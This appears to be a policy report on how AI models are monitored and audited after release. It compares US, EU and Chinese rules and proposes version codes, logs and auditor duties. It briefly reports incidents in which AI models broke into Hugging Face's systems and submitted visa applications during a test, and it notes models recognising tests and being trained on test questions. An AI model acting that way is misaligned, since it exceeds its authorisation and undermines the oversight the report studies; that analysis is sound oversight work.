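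Testing a nearly finished model makes sense, because early versions may behave quite differently. But no known part of the framework provides for checking that the company later serves the model the government examined, or for retesting it after an update. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Anyone can download and examine those, so leaving them out matters less for testing, but government reviewers can draw on classified knowledge that outside testers lack.

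Critics who want very different rules objected to the secrecy. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said that rules known only to tech companies can't protect the public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". While the rules stay secret, neither side can test whether they are fair or effective.

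The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among them, although many customers reach other companies' models through their clouds. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the signatories promised:

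- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Unlike the federal pre-release review, the accord covers models after release. But the external auditor judges the company's controls, and the results go to the board. The four layers include no public report and no deadline for disclosing a change or an incident. An auditor could correctly conclude that a company's process for detecting quality problems was sound even if it had missed one that month.

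The companies agreed on dates only on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

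The audits have no completion deadline. Oddly, companies must also hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to apply. This could work if the auditor helps define the test, but a company could also write the contract first and then fit the standards to what it covers. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor still have no complete definition, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor.

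Companies face no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies that mislead consumers. Companies can also be sued, and OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

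### Incident reports to the federal task force

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has taken a harder tone on incidents. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

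That incident caused no publicly known injury, and California's 15-day rule probably would not have covered it. The task force evidently wants reports on a wider range of events than state law covers, but it has not published a definition of those events or a reporting deadline. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

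### China's tests and filings

China regulates public chatbots mainly to control what they say, but its rules are unusually specific about testing. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The technical standard for the assessment requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

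Companies are also expected to repeat the assessment after a major model update, and they must report changes to the filed information within 10 working days. A company that finds its chatbot producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service that doesn't comply.

The filed details are quite general, so a small update may not alter them. The 1,000-question test is also too small to reliably detect a fall of two percentage points between two separate runs when the pass rate is near 90%, though it can detect a fall of about four. Many of the banned answers are political, so a chatbot could do well on this test by being better censored. Still, the American laws don't require a numerical test to be repeated after major updates.

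ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Canadian government guide, summarises the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023. Under the Process's principles, developers should test advanced systems internally and externally, before and throughout deployment, but the principles don't specify how often.

### Which rules reach a silent change

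These rules leave large gaps. For six weeks in 2025, for example, server faults at Anthropic gave some users worse answers from Claude. The model's weights had not changed, so a duty triggered by a "substantially modified" model would not obviously have applied, and the resulting errors, such as bad code and stray Thai characters, don't count as a catastrophic risk. If a hospital had built a high-risk tool on Claude, it would have to monitor the tool's performance and report any serious harm to patients, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the tool. Anthropic would owe the hospital whatever their contract required.

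The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would go uncovered in much the same way, because a law that applies to new or modified models can fail to cover a changed prompt.

California's and New York's laws apply to developers of very large models, not to companies that host small ones, so they wouldn't require such a host to announce a redirect like Together AI's in January 2026.

Disclosure at release may satisfy the law without informing users. A developer can describe a filter in a published report but not tell the people whose answers it weakens, as with Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

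The strongest duties about change are the Code of Practice's reassessment rule and, once they apply, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules require a new assessment after a substantial modification that the original assessment didn't foresee. Neither set of rules requires the provider to tell every user that a prompt, router or chip has changed. A contract may better protect a customer who relies on a snapshot. If a provider promises not to change a snapshot and then quantizes it, the customer can claim that the provider broke its promise without proving that the change was dangerous, but the customer first has to detect the change.

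### When the reporting clock starts

The incident deadlines are less strict than they look because they usually start when a company learns of an incident or decides that one has occurred. Claude's routing bug began on August 5, 2025, and complaints jumped on August 29. If a 15-day deadline had applied and had started with those complaints, Anthropic could have reported as late as September 13, nine days after it corrected the routing. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by September 1, almost four weeks after the bug began.

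A company with poor monitoring can easily meet a short reporting deadline because it seldom learns of incidents. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three speeds up reporting only after someone has noticed the problem. To shorten the delay before that, a law has to require monitoring as well as reporting. The EU's high-risk rules require both, while California's incident rule on its own requires only reporting.

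### The dispute over voluntary rules and independent auditors

Supporters of the accord argue that it produced commitments quickly in a field that changes too fast for detailed legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the signatories accept that governments may later turn the accord's measures into law. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety and innovation don't conflict. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models.

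The EU's experience lends this case some support. The Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, but its rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, largely because technical standards were late. It is also unclear which tests a law should require. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, favours outside assessment because it can reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. A law that specified today's benchmarks could oblige companies to keep running tests that models had learned to recognise.

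Critics reply that companies under commercial pressure will not police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face incident. An internal team without outside support may be no more effective than those employees were.

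A more specific objection, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, restrict the assessment to a few easy topics, and truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found no problems. Another developer could invite a demanding examination of everything, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships, and reports that state what the assessors left out.

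Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and her article discloses this. Rules that required accredited assessors would probably bring such firms more work and make it harder for university researchers and small technical groups to compete. Her commercial interest is a better reason to question the remedy than her description of the gap, which is easy to check against the accord. Accreditation can show that a firm follows proper procedures, which is useful for auditing release approvals, but it doesn't show that the firm can find a hidden trigger or tell when a model has recognised a test. Desai accepts that audits need technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals.

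Measurement of AI behaviour is too immature for statutes to specify particular benchmarks, but that doesn't justify leaving auditor independence undefined. A law can forbid auditors from reviewing controls they designed, or make them disclose who pays them, without better tests. Financial auditing has had rules of this kind for decades, though they have not always worked. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and then collapsed, as proof that fraud can destroy an auditor. The case also shows that the threat of ruin didn't stop a large auditor from approving a paying client's false accounts.

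### The rules compared

The table is current as of December 2026. "Developer" means the company that made the model, except in the row on high-risk systems, where the duties fall mainly on the company that sells the finished tool.

| Instrument | Before release | After release | Who sees the results | Deadlines | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Logs and continuous monitoring; new assessment after a substantial modification | Regulators | Incidents: 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
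| EU rules for models with systemic risk, in force | Risk assessment and adversarial tests | Continuing risk management, current documentation | AI Office; developers who build on the model get a description | Incidents: without undue delay | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Full assessment and model report | Monitoring, evaluator access, regular updates | AI Office; sometimes public summaries | Risky changes: assessment first. Incidents: 2 to 15 days | No separate penalty, but the Act still applies |
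| California SB 53, in force | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | New report for a substantially modified model | Public; incident reports go to the state | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Public and a state office | Incidents: 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
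| Illinois SB 315, enacted 2026 | Transparency report | Annual independent audit; new report for a modified model | Public, under the law's publication rules | Changes: report before deployment | Breach of state law |
| Federal review framework, voluntary | Up to 30 days of government testing | Nothing known | Government | Nothing known | No known penalty |
| White House accord, voluntary | Controls during training | Controls during deployment, with internal and external checks | Board committee | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; standards by January 31, 2027 | No penalty |
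| China's chatbot rules, in force | Security assessment with numerical targets | New assessment after major updates | Internet regulator | Changes to filed details: 10 working days | Orders to correct, or suspension |

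## How a transparency standard could require monitoring

An outside tester can often detect a change in a served model for a few cents, but can't tell what the provider changed, and current laws seldom require the provider to explain. A transparency standard could fill much of this gap by requiring providers to disclose a few facts and keep a few records. Each requirement has to be specific enough for someone else to check. For example, anyone can see whether an answer comes with a version code, but it is almost impossible to check a promise to "be open about changes".

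### What companies disclose voluntarily

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. For example, Amazon said in 2024 that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch, but in 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models.

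All 13 companies publish a change log, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Their customers can see that something has changed without knowing which version they are using. Only five companies disclose that they give outside researchers credits to use their models. Twelve publish capability tests, but only two publish the code and prompts needed to repeat them.

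Company interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) suggest that companies often give disclosure low priority unless it helps sell a product or a regulator requires it. The Index's results fit this fairly well, because its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

This is an argument for binding rules, though there is little evidence that such rules work. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on the Index than the others, but Wan and colleagues think the Code came too late to be the cause. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation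 Model Impacts* (2026) finds that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which it considers no substitute for informing the public.

### Eight duties that someone could check

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a version code to every answer, covering all layers of the system | Codes match internal records in a random sample | Initial engineering work | Attackers could see when a filter changes |
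| Publish a change log, and notify users of material changes | Every new code has an entry | Staff time and tests | Too many entries to read |
| Keep old snapshots available to auditors | Auditors can rerun old prompts | Chips to run them on | Old versions may have known security flaws |
| Store a baseline for each version | Full results, with proof of their date | Thousands of answers, and grading | Fixed questions leak |
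| Keep logs for a set period, with strict limits on stored text | Auditors can trace sample requests | Storage and privacy controls | Logs can expose users |
| Give auditors the same system as the public | Same codes, and no difference in a two-sample test | Regular comparisons | Some tests need safeguards off |
| Offer cheap research access and promise not to sue good-faith testers | Published terms, with counts of accepted and refused requests | Computing time | Attackers could pose as researchers |
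| Publish test methods and error rates | An outsider can repeat the test | Staff time | Developers could train on the test |

The version code makes most of the other duties easier to enforce. The provider lists everything that shapes an answer, including the weights, system prompt, filters, inference software, default settings and type of chip. It then hashes the list, as it would hash a weights file for attestation, and the server attaches the resulting code to each answer. Any change to the list produces a new code, but nobody can work out the prompt or the weights from it. This answers much of the usual objection about trade secrets. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods, but a hash doesn't reveal such details.

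The code has to come from the server that produced the answer. The requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025 would then have carried a different code from the rest, and users could have compared the two groups. The list also has to include the software that assembles the model's input, because Grok's July 2025 fault began there. If the prompt contains the date or the user's name, the provider should hash the template rather than the completed prompt. Otherwise, every answer would have its own code. A dishonest provider could still send false codes, so auditors need to check samples against internal records, or use attestation where the hardware supports it.

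Diakopoulos points out that auditors may need access to several companies, since deployers often build on other companies' models. A deployer that adds its own instructions should therefore attach a second code for what it added.

Storing an old snapshot costs far less than keeping it running. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and needs 32 chips at $3 an hour each. Storage at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $40 a month. Running the model all year would cost about $840,000, compared with $4,800 for a 50-hour audit. A standard could therefore let providers switch old versions off as long as they can restart them within a few days. Providers would also have to keep the old prompts and software, since the weights alone wouldn't reproduce the system.

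Logs can be cheap too if most of them contain no text. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and keeps a 200-byte record of the time, version code, server and any error for each one, the records add up to 73 terabytes a year, which costs about $1,500 a month to store at the same price. The provider could keep these records for a year and the full text of a small random sample for a month. Both would need limits on access, even the records without text.

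Research access costs little by comparison. The 7,000 answers needed to detect a drop from 90% to 88% would cost about $70 at one cent each. A provider could keep attackers out by vetting people who want to run dangerous tests, and leave harmless tests open to everyone.

Published methods should include the number of answers, the grader's error rates and the smallest change the test could reliably detect. Governments that test models should meet the same standard, which the White House's unpublished framework does not.

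### A system-prompt edit on a Tuesday

Suppose an employee adds "Keep answers about medicines brief" to a chatbot's system prompt, and the company doesn't announce the change. The share of these answers that leave out an important warning rises from 2% to 8%. The chatbot answers 50,000 questions about medicines a day, so about 3,000 more answers a day now lack an important warning.

We assume that under the full set of duties, the company has one day to explain each new version code, an outside tracker checks the code every hour, and an auditor is on call.

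| Who | Today's typical practice | With all eight duties |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Some notice shorter answers within days, but not the missing warnings | Can see a new code at 10 a.m. on Tuesday; receive a notice about the warnings by Friday |
| Outside tracker | Nothing, if it tests only the developer interface; a change in length on Wednesday, if it tests the app daily | An unexplained code by 11 a.m. on Tuesday; more missing warnings by that evening |
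| Auditor | The edit, at the next annual audit, if anyone kept the old prompt and the auditor asks for it | The line responsible, by Thursday |
| Regulator | Probably nothing, unless someone reports a serious injury | A missed deadline on Wednesday; the number of answers affected by Friday |

Today, a tracker can easily test the wrong product, because the developer interface usually doesn't include the chatbot's system prompt. With all eight duties in place, the tracker can query the same system as the public. It needs about 200 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 8%, and its baseline already contains the old answers. The auditor can then run the old and new versions side by side and remove the new line to see whether the warnings return. The auditor can also use the logs to count how many answers carried the new code, and the sample of full text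 to estimate how many of those concerned medicines.

None of this would show whether anyone took a dangerous combination of medicines. The timetable also depends on the code changing automatically. If the employee bypassed that, the tracker would have to rely on its regular tests, which would reveal the missing warnings only if they included questions about medicines.

### When a change is big enough to announce

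Every update alters some outputs, so a standard has to define which changes are material enough that the provider must announce them to users. California lets each developer set this threshold.

One option is to list the types of change that require an announcement, such as new weights, compressed weights, and edits to the system prompt, filters or default settings. An employee can tell at once whether a change is on the list, without measuring anything. But the list would include trivial edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, and might miss changes that nobody had thought to list, such as the load-balancing change at Anthropic in August 2025.

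A standard could also require providers to measure behaviour before and after each update and announce any change above a set size. If the rule applies only to statistically significant changes, however, providers have a reason to test less. Suppose a pass rate falls from 90% to 89%. With 500 answers from each version, the margin of error is 3.7 points, so the fall isn't significant and the provider doesn't have to announce it. With 10,000 answers from each, the margin is 0.8 points, so a provider that tests more carefully has to announce the same fall.

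A better rule makes the provider show that the change is small. It can skip the announcement only if

$$|d| + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

where *d* is the measured change, SE is its standard error and Δ is the largest change that needs no announcement. With Δ set at two points, the provider with 500 answers has to announce the change, because 1 + 3.7 is more than 2. The provider with 10,000 answers doesn't, because 1 + 0.8 is less than 2.

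Under this rule, a provider that tracks 20 behaviours with pass rates near 90% needs about 9,300 answers per behaviour for an unchanged system to meet all 20 limits about four times in five. That is about 185,000 answers per update, or $1,850 at a cent each, excluding grading. Comparing answers prompt by prompt would reduce the number. The provider also has to compare each version with the last one it announced, since a score that fell by 1.5 points a month could otherwise drop 18 points in a year without an announcement. A behavioural threshold also covers only the behaviours that somebody chose to measure.

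### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

Under the remaining option, a regulator approves a plan for future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves such plans, which it calls predetermined change control plans, for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

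The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, which the 2025 edition replaced, called the three parts the Description of Modifications, the Modification Protocol and the Impact Assessment. It recommended a limited number of specific changes, each with a test and a pass mark chosen beforehand. The device had to stay within its intended use. The FDA would consider automatic updates and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries on them. Manufacturers were to tell users on the label that updates might change how the device performed, and could report completed changes in a version history.

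The guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded," and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop the manufacturer from selling it.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, is a practical example. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the developer, as with the rule above, had to prove that an update met the accuracy targets set for the original version and was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

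Most manufacturers haven't used the option. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Later figures may be higher, because the FDA didn't issue its final guidance until that December.

A general chatbot would be much harder to cover than a lung program, which has one intended use and patients whose diagnoses doctors can check. People ask a chatbot about almost anything, and its provider may change it every week. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's model also can't promise what that company will change. These plans therefore suit narrow, high-stakes products whose makers control the model or have a contract that keeps its version fixed.

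For general services, a standard could combine a list of changes with a threshold for behavioural change. Providers would have to log every change on the list, but notify users only of changes that might exceed the threshold. A spelling correction, for example, would need only a one-line log entry.

### Who pays, and who has to comply

Providers would pay for their own records and tests, and would probably pass the cost on to customers. An auditor that a provider chooses and pays has a reason to please that provider, so a regulator could instead charge providers a fee based on revenue and assign the auditors itself. Outside trackers would probably need public or charitable money, since everyone benefits from their results whether or not they pay.

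Rao and colleagues list administrative burden among the barriers to monitoring, and one company told the Index's researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Software can do some of the checking. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that didn't submit reports. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check everything.

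Small companies can manage disclosure. Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66 on the Index, above Google's 41 and OpenAI's 35, and all four prepared their own reports. Repeated testing is a bigger burden. At $1,850 an update, testing would cost a company that changed something every working day about $460,000 a year. A fair standard would require every company that serves the public to provide version codes and a change log. It would impose the more expensive duties only on companies with many users or high-risk customers such as hospitals.

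Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), so a standard needs to cover them too. The developer of such a model can publish a fingerprint of the weights and a baseline, but it can't control what thousands of hosts do with their copies. Each host should therefore be responsible for the layers it controls, including any compression. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no users to notify. Hosts of open-weight models are easier to audit, because anyone can keep the original weights for comparison. However, a host in another country may ignore the standard.

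### When the test becomes the target

If a standard relies on a fixed set of questions, providers will have a reason to train their models on those questions. A chatbot could then keep perfect scores on the 20 tracked behaviours while getting worse at everything else. Private questions that change regularly reduce this risk. Some questions should also come from recent complaints and incidents, which a provider can't predict as easily.

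Companies can also tailor their disclosures to score well under a transparency standard. For the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample disclosures for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the same format. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history. IBM supplied the information, so it had more likely prepared carefully than cheated, but a less scrupulous company could copy the format and leave out the substance. The researchers had already tightened some indicators because earlier editions gave points for descriptions too vague to be useful.

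A provider could also hide an important change among hundreds of trivial log entries. To prevent this, each entry should identify which layer changed and include the measured effect on each tracked behaviour, in a form that software can sort. A hospital could then choose to receive alerts only when answers about medicines change.

Test questions and numerical limits are best left to a technical body that can revise them often. The duties to identify versions, keep records and admit auditors depend much less on current technology, so a legislature could write those into law now.
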